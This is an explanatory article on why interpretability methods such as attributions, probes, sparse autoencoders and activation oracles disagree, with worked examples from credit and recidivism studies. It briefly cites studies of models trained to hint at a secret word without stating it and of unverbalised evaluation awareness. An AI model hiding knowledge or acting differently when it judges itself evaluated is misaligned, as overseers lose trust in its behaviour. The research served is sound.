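# What disagreement between interpretability methods reveals about a model

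## What the main interpretability methods measure, and when two of them disagree

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but the network stores what it learns in millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read directly. Researchers have therefore developed several kinds of tool. Some score the inputs by how much each one contributed to an output. Others look for a concept in the network's internal activity, break that activity into recurring parts, or use a language model trained to describe it in words. These tools often give conflicting accounts of the same network.

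Two interpretability methods might disagree because the network's computation is too complex for any short summary. They might also disagree because one of them is faulty, or because they measure different things under the same name. To tell these cases apart, we need to know each method's input, its output and the quantity it estimates.

### Activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. A large language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each input, computes a list of *d* numbers for every token at every layer. Each of these lists is a vector *h*, called an activation.

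Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a layer adds its result to the existing activation and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output,

where attention moves information between token positions and the MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most of the methods below read from it or write to it.

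No operation in the residual stream gives its individual coordinates a special role, so a concept the model represents is more likely to correspond to a direction in the *d*-dimensional space than to a single coordinate. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation, with good support for some concepts and clear counterexamples for others. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both depend on this approximation.

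### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method takes a model *f* and one example *x*, and returns one score for each input feature: each pixel, each word, or each entry on a loan form. Many of these methods satisfy a property called completeness,

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′),

where φᵢ is the score of feature *i* and *x′* is the baseline, a reference input such as all zeros or the average example. The scores then divide up the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

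Completeness requires the attributions to add up to a fixed total but doesn't determine how to divide that total among the features. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the example and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. LIME randomly perturbs the example many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change in expected output it brings, averaged over every possible order. Researchers can also apply these methods to internal features instead of inputs.

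These recipes depend on choices that a user rarely sees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts them into five kinds: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from baseline to example, which perturbed inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass backwards through the layers. Each method usually needs only some of these.

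A feature's Shapley value can depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a hospital model outputs 1 if a patient is over 65 and 0 otherwise. Half the patients are over 65, and exactly those patients draw a pension. The model receives pension status as a second input but ignores it. For a patient over 65, the Shapley calculation divides the difference between the model's output and its average output, 1 − ½ = ½, among the two features. If an absent feature is replaced with the value from a randomly chosen patient, age gets ½ and pension status gets 0. If an absent feature is treated as unknown, the calculation averages only over patients who match on the known features, and each feature gets ¼ because pension status alone reveals the age group. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures which features the model uses, while the second measures what each feature reveals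 about the output. Sarpong and Commey call these two notions of absence interventional and conditional, and they coincide when the features are statistically independent.

### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, say positive and negative film reviews, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe computes

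score = w · h + b,

where *w* is a learned direction and *b* a constant. A score above zero counts as "positive review". The output is a prediction for each activation, together with an accuracy on examples that the researcher held back from training.

A probe can reach high accuracy because its classifier is flexible enough to memorise almost anything. A standard safeguard is the control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy reflects the classifier more than the activations.

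### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It takes an activation and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Here d₁ to d_m are the dictionary directions, usually several times as many as the activation has numbers, and the strengths z₁ to z_m are almost all zero on any one input. In its original form, training minimises

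‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large collection of activations, where *D* is the whole dictionary. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. The setting λ decides how much reconstruction to give up for sparsity.

The result is a list of active SAE features and their strengths, without labels. To name a feature, researchers gather the passages on which it is most active and have a person or a language model describe what the passages share. A statement such as "the model's flattery feature is active here" therefore depends on both the decomposition and the naming, either of which can be wrong.

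### Learned explainers

The newest family of methods replaces the classifier with a language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models that take another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and answer in words. For example, one can give such a model three activations from layer 18, collected while the target model reads a film review, and ask whether the sentiment is positive.

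The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation, and at an early layer the procedure adds the activation *v* to whatever the oracle holds at that placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the vector it is added to. Training then uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involve predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation was taken.

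This training partly carries over to other kinds of questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in only 21% of cases, though the best competing interpretability tool did so in 4%. The word never appeared in the target model's input text, so the oracle must have drawn on something the model had learned.

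### Interventions

All the tools so far leave the target model's internal state alone, although some attribution methods alter its input. In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state and measures what happens to the output. The state may be a single activation, the part of it along one direction, or a whole component of the network. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing a component *S* on input *x* as

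effect = M(output of the intact model) − M(output after replacing S),

where *M* is a number the researcher cares about, such as the probability that the model refuses a request. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is 0.7.

The replacement can take several forms. Ablation sets the component to zero or to its average. Patching inserts the value that the component had on another input, and steering adds a chosen direction. To delete only what a linear probe reads, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

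h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

Researchers often use interventions to check whether other explanations are faithful. But the measured effect of an intervention can also depend on the researcher's choices, such as where the inserted value comes from and how strongly to apply it.

### From the question to the quantity

A method's target quantity is the exact quantity it estimates, which is usually narrower than the question its user wants to answer. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for the main families of methods, and the first four rows below condense that analysis. The row on learned explainers follows a distinction in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) between a concept that is present in an activation and a concept that the oracle can put into the right words.

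| Method | What users want to know | What it estimates | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs were responsible for this output? | Sensitivity near this input, or contribution relative to a chosen baseline | Other baselines and notions of absence give other scores |
| Probe | Does the model represent this concept and use it? | Whether a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation | The model may make no use of what the classifier can read |
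| Sparse autoencoder | What are the basic units of the model's representations? | A dictionary that trades reconstruction against sparsity | Other dictionaries may do equally well |
| Intervention | Which component is the mechanism behind this behaviour? | The average change in output under one kind of replacement, on the tested inputs | Other components may have the same effect |
| Learned explainer | What information does this activation hold? | The text that the explainer produces from the activation and the question | The explainer may miss what is there, or infer its answer by another route |

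Probes have caused the most confusion. An activation can carry information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and others, who removed linguistic properties from a language model's activations and found no correlation between how easily a probe detects a property and how much the model depends on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the other families of methods on the same grounds. Attributions often measure local sensitivity when people want to know the effect of a meaningful change, and a sparse feature can help reconstruct an activation without being used in the model's computation. The paper promotes a rival approach that builds the explanation into training, but defenders of after-the-fact methods agree with it on this point.

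The gap in the last row has a more specific cause, which is that an explainer could reconstruct the text the target model was reading and answer from that text, as any reader could. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this shortcut to be severe and widespread. Even a correct answer may therefore be little evidence of the activation's role in the model.

Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. It classified 53.5% of them as worded in a way that could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, for instance "the model encodes" where the evidence was a probe. The share drops to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted. The figure is rough, because seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).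 It also concerns only wording, so the underlying findings may be sound. But two papers that both say "the model encodes X" may have estimated different things, and a reader who compares only the wording will see contradictions that don't exist.

### Disagreement

Two methods disagree when a researcher applies them to the same question about the same model and input and gets answers that cannot both be true.

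One person might say that the next town is 40 kilometres away and another that it is 55. If the first measured a straight line on the map and the second measured the road, both are right. If both drove the same road with working odometers, at least one of them has made a mistake.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares studies that used sparse autoencoder features to classify text. Gallifant and others compared the features with the model's activation at the last token and reported good results for the features. Kantamneni and others also let the ordinary probe use the activations of all tokens, and much of the features' apparent advantage disappeared. The two studies used different baselines, and the survey concludes that their results need not contradict each other. It does not attribute the whole difference to the choice of baseline, because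 the studies also used different features and classifiers, and nobody had compared the baselines with everything else held equal.

Two methods truly disagree only when they address more closely matched questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers give an activation oracle one activation and ask, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The oracle might answer "deployment" while a probe classifies the same activation as "evaluation". If both outputs refer to the model's own assessment of its situation, one of them is false. If the probe has only learned to recognise prompts that look like tests, the outputs may both be true, since a prompt can look like a test without the model treating it as one. Whether two methods disagree can therefore depend on what the labels in a training set meant.

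### Four sources of conflict

We use "conflict" for any two outputs that appear incompatible, whether or not they disagree in the strict sense. A conflict has four possible sources, and more than one can be present at once.

**Different target quantities.** The methods estimate different quantities, and the conflict disappears once the researcher states both. In the hospital model, for example, the two features score ½ and 0 under one notion of absence, and ¼ and ¼ under the other. Sarpong and Commey's general principle for attribution is that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, path and other choices. Taken literally, this slightly understates the value of such comparisons, because they can also reveal something about the data. In the hospital case, the difference between the two sets of scores reveals that age and pension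 status go together in the data.

**Method error** occurs when a method measures its own target quantity inaccurately. For example, LIME may have drawn too few random perturbations, or an SAE may have trained badly because of a poor setting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists other unreliable outputs, including attributions that shift when the data change only slightly. Learned explainers can also err by being vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Better settings, more samples or better training would reduce disagreements caused by method error.

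**Non-uniqueness.** Several incompatible explanations can pass the same test, and running that test more carefully will not show which is right. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. A simple mathematical example is an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. One can apply any reversible remixing to its internal features after the encoder and undo it before the decoder. The reconstruction is exactly as good, but every feature now means something else. A sparsity penalty removes much of this freedom but does not guarantee a unique dictionary of features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a more extreme result, that methods for matching a network's internal states to the steps of a simple algorithm can, in general, find a match even in a network with random weights.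 Finding a match therefore does not by itself show that the network carries out the algorithm.

**Methods can disagree because they summarise the same model structure differently.** Each method may be accurate about part of a structure that its output format cannot fully represent. For example, a concept may occupy a plane in activation space, while a linear probe can return only one direction. Two researchers who train probes on different datasets may then find different directions in the same plane, both partly correct. Similarly, when an output depends on two inputs jointly, an attribution method that gives one score per input has to divide the joint effect between them somehow. This kind of disagreement carries information about the model, because its cause would be absent if the concept occupied a single line or the inputs acted separately.

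Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the methods are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause. The seven language models that classified the wording of claims are not fully independent, because they learned from overlapping text. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the models' agreement as a check on consistency, not a guarantee of validity.

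## Loan and recidivism models: attribution methods that rank the inputs differently

The first systematic measurements of disagreement between interpretability methods compared feature attribution methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said they often get explanations that disagree.

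In the interviews, 24 of the 25 participants considered the raw scores incomparable, because a LIME score is a coefficient in a linear model while SHAP scores add up to a predicted probability. They judged disagreement by which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each feature pushed the prediction up or down. One participant recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

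### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model considers a loan applicant likely to default, and return these scores:

| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.40 | 1 | −0.30 | 2 |
| Missed payments | +0.30 | 2 | +0.50 | 1 |
| Open loans | +0.20 | 3 | −0.20 | 3 |
| Age | −0.10 | 4 | −0.05 | 5 |
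| Loan size | +0.05 | 5 | +0.10 | 4 |

The ranks ignore the signs. Four of the measures look only at the top *k* features of each method. Feature agreement is the share of those features that the two methods have in common:

feature agreement = |top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*.

With *k* = 3, both methods have income, missed payments and open loans at the top, so feature agreement is 3/3 = 1. The other two measures use a chosen set of features, here all five. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

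ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature *i* and *n* is the number of features. The differences here are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The next table gives all six measures for this example and their average values for two methods that rank the features and assign the signs at random.

| Measure | What it counts | Example | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
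| Feature agreement | Features in both top-*k* lists | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | ... that also have the same rank | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | ... that also have the same sign | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Signed rank agreement | ... that have the same rank and sign | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.8 | 0.5 |

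The same two explanations can agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another, so a report that two methods "agree 80%" means little without the name of the measure.

If two methods ranked *n* features at random, their top-*k* lists would have an average feature agreement of *k*/*n* and an average rank agreement of 1/*n*. Krishna and colleagues often compare the top five features on a dataset that has only seven. Any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average, so high feature agreement on that dataset is weak evidence that two methods agree.

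### The results on COMPAS and German Credit

The dataset with seven features comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It covers 4,937 defendants and includes their age, race, sex and number of prior crimes. Krishna and colleagues trained models to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk. They trained other models to predict who was a credit risk, using German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and two models built from decision trees (a random forest and gradient-boosted trees).

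They then applied six attribution methods. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. The other four, including Integrated Gradients, use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. Vanilla Gradient reports the gradient at the example itself, SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the example, and Gradient × Input multiplies it by the feature's value. Tree models have no usable gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP apply to them.

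On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom for the other. Rank agreement fell as the comparison included more features. The patterns on German Credit were similar, and the disagreement was sometimes stronger.

Too little sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and settled on 2,000. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes a more direct check, running each method repeatedly on an unchanged model with different random seeds. In its comparisons of SHAP and LIME, a change in attribution counts as large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes that reseeding alone produces.

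Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but each method consistently disagreed with both methods in the other pair. This pattern held for every measure, every value of *k*, and both the logistic regression and the neural network.

### Disagreement about an additive model

Logistic regression is a useful test case because its structure is fully known. It computes the log-odds of an outcome, log(p/(1 − p)), as a weighted sum:

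log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n.

Each feature contributes a term that depends only on that feature. If attribution methods disagreed only because some models are too complex for a short summary to capture, they should agree here.

Suppose a bank's model gives the log-odds of default as −5 + 2 × (missed payments) + 1 × (open loans). An applicant has one missed payment and three open loans, while the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments and 3.5 open loans. Applied to the log-odds, the methods give:

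| Method | Score for feature *i* | Missed payments | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad | wᵢ | +2 | +1 |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero | wᵢxᵢ | +2 | +3 |
| SHAP, interventional | wᵢ(xᵢ − average xᵢ) | +1 | −0.5 |

Missed payments matter most in the first row and open loans in the second. In the third row, open loans lower the predicted risk because this applicant has fewer than average. All the numbers are correct, but the rows measure different things. The first shows the effect of one more missed payment or one more loan, the second compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payments or open loans, and the third compares the applicant with the average. A similar difference could explain why the bankruptcy counted both for and against a loan denial.

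The table also reproduces the pattern Krishna and colleagues found. On this kind of model, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad share one formula, and Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients share another. Sarpong and Commey use plain gradients and KernelSHAP as their example of methods that compute different quantities, and remark that it would be strange if the two agreed.

However, researchers often explain the probability instead of the log-odds. The conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear, so one feature's effect on the probability depends on the values of the others. This doesn't change the rankings from the four gradient methods, because the conversion multiplies all of a method's scores by the same factor, but it can slightly change SHAP's ranking. On the log-odds scale, the logistic regression has no structure that could cause a conflict, so any disagreement there must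 come from the methods' formulas, their settings or sampling error.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that eight popular methods, including all six in this comparison, fit a simple function to the model near the example. They differ only in which nearby points they use and how they measure the error of the fit. The paper also proves that no method can be the best fit for every choice of nearby points. A user who wants to know the effect of small changes to an application may therefore need a different method from one who wants to compare it with a typical application.

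### Does disagreement grow with complexity?

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity. They found that disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for the logistic regression, on both datasets and across the measures. They reason that a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one and that its features' contributions are harder to separate, so different methods would be more likely to produce different false explanations.

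The curvature of a neural network plausibly adds to the disagreement that the methods' formulas already cause. In a logistic regression the weights are the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradient must give the same ranking. In a neural network the gradient can change from one point to the next, so averaging it over nearby points can change the ranking. Both explanations can still be true, since the gradient at a point and the average gradient around it are both real properties of the model.

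The evidence for the suggestion is thin. "Similar or stronger" includes cases in which the neural network added nothing. Krishna and colleagues also did not measure how complex the trained models were, so we can't tell how much extra structure the neural network learned. It had many more weights than the logistic regression but was slightly less accurate (73% against 75% on COMPAS, and 64% against 65% on German Credit), so any extra structure did not improve its predictions. That structure may still have affected the explanations, since attribution methods describe the function a model computes, however accurate it is.

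The image results also fit poorly with a simple link between model complexity and disagreement. Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a large image classifier. When they divided each image into a few meaningful regions and scored the regions, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When they scored individual pixels with gradient methods, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Both comparisons used the same model, so its complexity cannot explain the difference. The methods and the size of the scored units both changed, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

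A rival explanation, the number of features, could explain why German Credit sometimes showed more disagreement than COMPAS, as Krishna and colleagues suggest. Part of the effect would be arithmetic, since two random rankings have an average rank agreement of 1/7 (0.14) on seven features and 1/20 (0.05) on twenty. The number of features cannot explain the difference between the neural network and the logistic regression, which used the same features.

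To check, they added two datasets, the larger with 128 features, and compared neural networks using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose values for random rankings do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features. However, LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset, perhaps because both must estimate the effects of all 128 features from a limited number of samples. The number of features therefore seems to affect disagreement for some methods and measures, but it does not seem to be a general cause.

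"Complexity" may be too broad a term. *GRANITE* (2026) names two narrower causes of disagreement, interactions between features and statistical dependence between them. It divides the data into regions where both are weak so that the explanations become consistent. Its claim that explanations agree when both are absent applies to methods that differ only in how they treat interactions and dependence, so it does not cover a gradient and a SHAP value, which can conflict even in the two-feature loan model.

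### Training a model so that its explanations agree

A more direct way to find out whether the model matters is to keep the attribution methods fixed and change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this by adding a penalty for disagreement to the training of small neural networks:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explainers.

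The penalty fell as the two explainers, Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, produced more correlated scores and rankings. The setting λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and agreement, and at λ = 0 the network trains normally.

On a dataset of Californian housing, training with λ = 0.5 raised the pairwise rank agreement between these two methods from 87% to 96% on examples the network had not seen. It also raised agreement between methods not used in training, for example from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME.

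The cost in accuracy was small in the main setting:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

There is little reason to use a network that does worse than a simple model like logistic regression. One variant, whose penalty used only the correlation between the raw scores, did worse, with an accuracy of 80.3% on California Housing.

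A network might also reduce the penalty by making all its explanations equally useless. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added as many random features as real ones and counted how often a method ranked at least one random feature among the top five. A random ranking would include one more than 98% of the time. On the Electricity data, the rate for LIME was 11.8% for ordinary networks and 9.1% for networks trained with the penalty. The rate also fell or barely changed for most other combinations of method and dataset, but it rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. The explanations were therefore worse in that case, but training for agreement had not made them useless in general.

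Another possibility is that the training simply made the networks more linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured linearity by taking flat slices through the input space and fitting a linear function to the network's output on each one. The fit improved as λ increased. They then made other networks more linear using weight decay, which penalises large weights. The linear fit improved by a similar amount, but agreement hardly changed, so greater linearity alone was not enough to raise it.

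This is less surprising given that the two-feature loan model is exactly linear and still gets conflicting rankings. In a more linear network, the gradient varies less from one point to another, but the methods may still multiply it by different quantities. Training on agreement itself can also move the network towards functions for which the different formulas happen to give similar rankings.

The experiment changed only the model's learned function and kept the architecture and data the same, so it shows that the learned function affects how much attribution methods disagree. It is stronger evidence for this than the comparison between the neural network and the logistic regression. It doesn't show that the amount of disagreement measures complexity. It also doesn't resolve any disagreement about the original network, so a bank that adopts this method gets more consistent explanations of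 a new model, while its old model's decisions remain just as hard to explain. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable.

### Agreement between models

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports regressions of agreement on properties of the data, but the agreement is between different models under the same attribution method. The regressions therefore don't directly test the link between complexity and agreement among different methods on the same model.

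They asked whether SHAP and LIME reveal how the features relate to the outcome in the world, as many business researchers assume. They simulated 81 datasets with known rules, varying the number of features, the correlation between features, and the number of nonlinear and interaction terms. For each dataset, they took the ten best models they could find, all with accuracies within three percentage points of each other. They then measured how often two models predicted the same label and how strongly their SHAP or LIME rankings correlated.

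Each additional interaction term in the rule was associated with a 16.9% drop in agreement between the predictions of equally accurate models, and each nonlinear term with a 12.4% drop. Neither had a consistent effect on agreement between the models' explanations. The only significant factor there was correlation between the features, and its effect was small. These results don't show whether more complex data would make LIME and SHAP disagree more about any one of the models.

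The explanations could still differ greatly. In one simulated dataset, SHAP ranked the same feature first in one model and eleventh out of twenty in another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a similar reversal on COMPAS. For defendants whom both models classified the same way, SHAP ranked the number of prior convictions first in a boosted-tree model and age first in a logistic regression. Both explanations can be correct, because the two models may use the features differently. Two analysts who each train their own model could easily mistake this difference for a conflict between methods.

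Agreement between models is still useful for judging claims about the data. Ragodos and colleagues compared each model's SHAP ranking with the ranking SHAP gave for the true rule. The match was much closer on datasets where the ten models agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for LIME). If many equally accurate models rank the features in the same way, the ranking is more likely to reflect the data than chance effects of training one model. But the models may share a mistake, and the result doesn't help explain why one particular model rejected an applicant.

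### A credit-risk comparison from 2026

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) measures agreement between models and between attribution methods in a study of credit risk. The models in its combined predictor agreed well on which features mattered. SHAP and LIME agreed less. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

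The methods' rankings of the eight shared features had a Kendall correlation of 0.43. This measure is the number of feature pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The methods agreed on the order of about 20 of the 28 pairs (71%), compared with an expected 50% for random rankings. With so few features, chance alone could produce a correlation this strong (p = 0.18).

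These rankings cover the whole dataset, whereas Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of individual predictions, so the study only broadly supports their finding. SHAP and LIME can largely agree on which features matter but disagree on which matters most. An applicant who asks for the main reason behind a decision could therefore get a different answer depending on the method used.

### How data scientists choose

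Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, to compare pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers selected the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in general. They write in the main text that they chose examples with high disagreement, but in an appendix that they chose examples with the highest rank correlation.

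When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory, stability or publication date. Another third were based on intuition, for example that prior crimes ought to matter. In 23% of cases they preferred LIME or SHAP because the data was tabular.

Judging explanations by intuition is particularly risky on data like these. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who rejects such an explanation because it looks wrong may miss the most important warning. The explanation may also mislead, because the method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which makes the score depend on how the engineers encoded race as a number.

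Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Twelve either relied on personal rules of thumb or had no clear way to resolve the conflict. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model, though faithfulness measures can disagree too. Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding what the explanation is for, then choosing the method that best suits that purpose. In the two-feature loan model, an applicant who wants to know how much one fewer open loan would lower the predicted risk needs the gradient, while a bank that wants to know why this applicant scored differently from the average needs the SHAP values.

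## A three-input function: how interactions and baselines make attributions disagree

In a trained loan model several causes of disagreement act at once, and researchers can't easily remove one of them to see whether the attribution methods then agree. With a function of three inputs they can. Take

f(a, b, c) = 2a + 3bc

at the example a = b = c = 1, where the output is 5, and use (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, where the output is 0. Input a contributes on its own. Inputs b and c contribute only jointly, because 3bc is zero whenever either of them is zero.

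### Four methods, two answers

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the function's slope at the example:

score of i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The slopes are 2 for a, 3c = 3 for b, and 3b = 3 for c. Every input equals 1, so the scores are (2, 3, 3).

Deletion, also called occlusion, sets one input to its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

score of i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).

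Removing a lowers the output by 2, to 3. Removing either b or c alone lowers it by 3, to 2. The scores are again (2, 3, 3).

The Shapley value, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, has the formula

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ],

where *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over all sets of inputs that leave out *i*, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from versions that average over a dataset. With three inputs there are six orderings:

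| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Whichever of b and c arrives last gets all 3 units, and each arrives last in half of the orderings.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the example:

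score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here the line passes through the points (α, α, α). The slope for a is 2 everywhere. The slope for b is 3c, which equals 3α on the line and rises steadily from 0 to 3, so its average is 1.5. The slope for c also averages 1.5, so the scores are (2, 1.5, 1.5).

Input a therefore ranks last under gradient × input and deletion, and first under Shapley values and integrated gradients. All four calculations are exact, so sampling error does not cause the disagreement.

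### Removing the interaction

Now replace 3bc with 1.5b + 1.5c, which gives the additive function

g(a, b, c) = 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c.

Its output is still 5 at the example and 0 at the baseline. The slopes are now constant, and each input's contribution doesn't depend on the values of the others, so all four methods give (2, 1.5, 1.5).

The earlier gap therefore came from the interaction, and it measures the interaction's size. For f, the deletion scores add up to 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, although the output is 5. Removing either b or c removes the whole term 3bc, so deletion counts its 3 units twice. Shapley values and integrated gradients count them once and split them equally between b and c, giving each 1.5. Someone who wants to know how far the output would fall without b needs the deletion score of 3. The score of 1.5 is useful for dividing the output among the inputs.

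Shapley values and integrated gradients give identical scores for f and g, even though removing b lowers the output by 3 units in one function and 1.5 in the other. The deletion scores let a user tell the two functions apart, which these identical scores cannot do. The disagreement between methods here therefore contains information about the model that neither Shapley values nor integrated gradients contain.

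Methods can agree even when a function has interactions, because the interactions can cancel. For example, when all four inputs to (b − d)(c − e) are 1 and the baseline is all zeros, every method gives every input a score of 0. Yet the function consists only of interactions, and setting b and c to zero together raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Changing only the baseline

If the baseline for the additive function g moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), input a has the same value in the baseline as in the example. Its score is then 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 under deletion, Shapley values and integrated gradients. The scores change from (2, 1.5, 1.5) to (0, 1.5, 1.5), and a drops from first place to last. This reversal is as large as the one the interaction caused, even though g has no interactions and the methods are unchanged. Gradient × input has no baseline setting, so its score for a is still 2.

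The choice of baseline also affects how much interaction there is to find. Return to f = 2a + 3bc with the baseline (0, 1, 0). Deletion, Shapley values and integrated gradients now all give (2, 0, 3). Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the general formula for such a product. The part that belongs jointly to b and c is

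3(b − b′)(c − c′),

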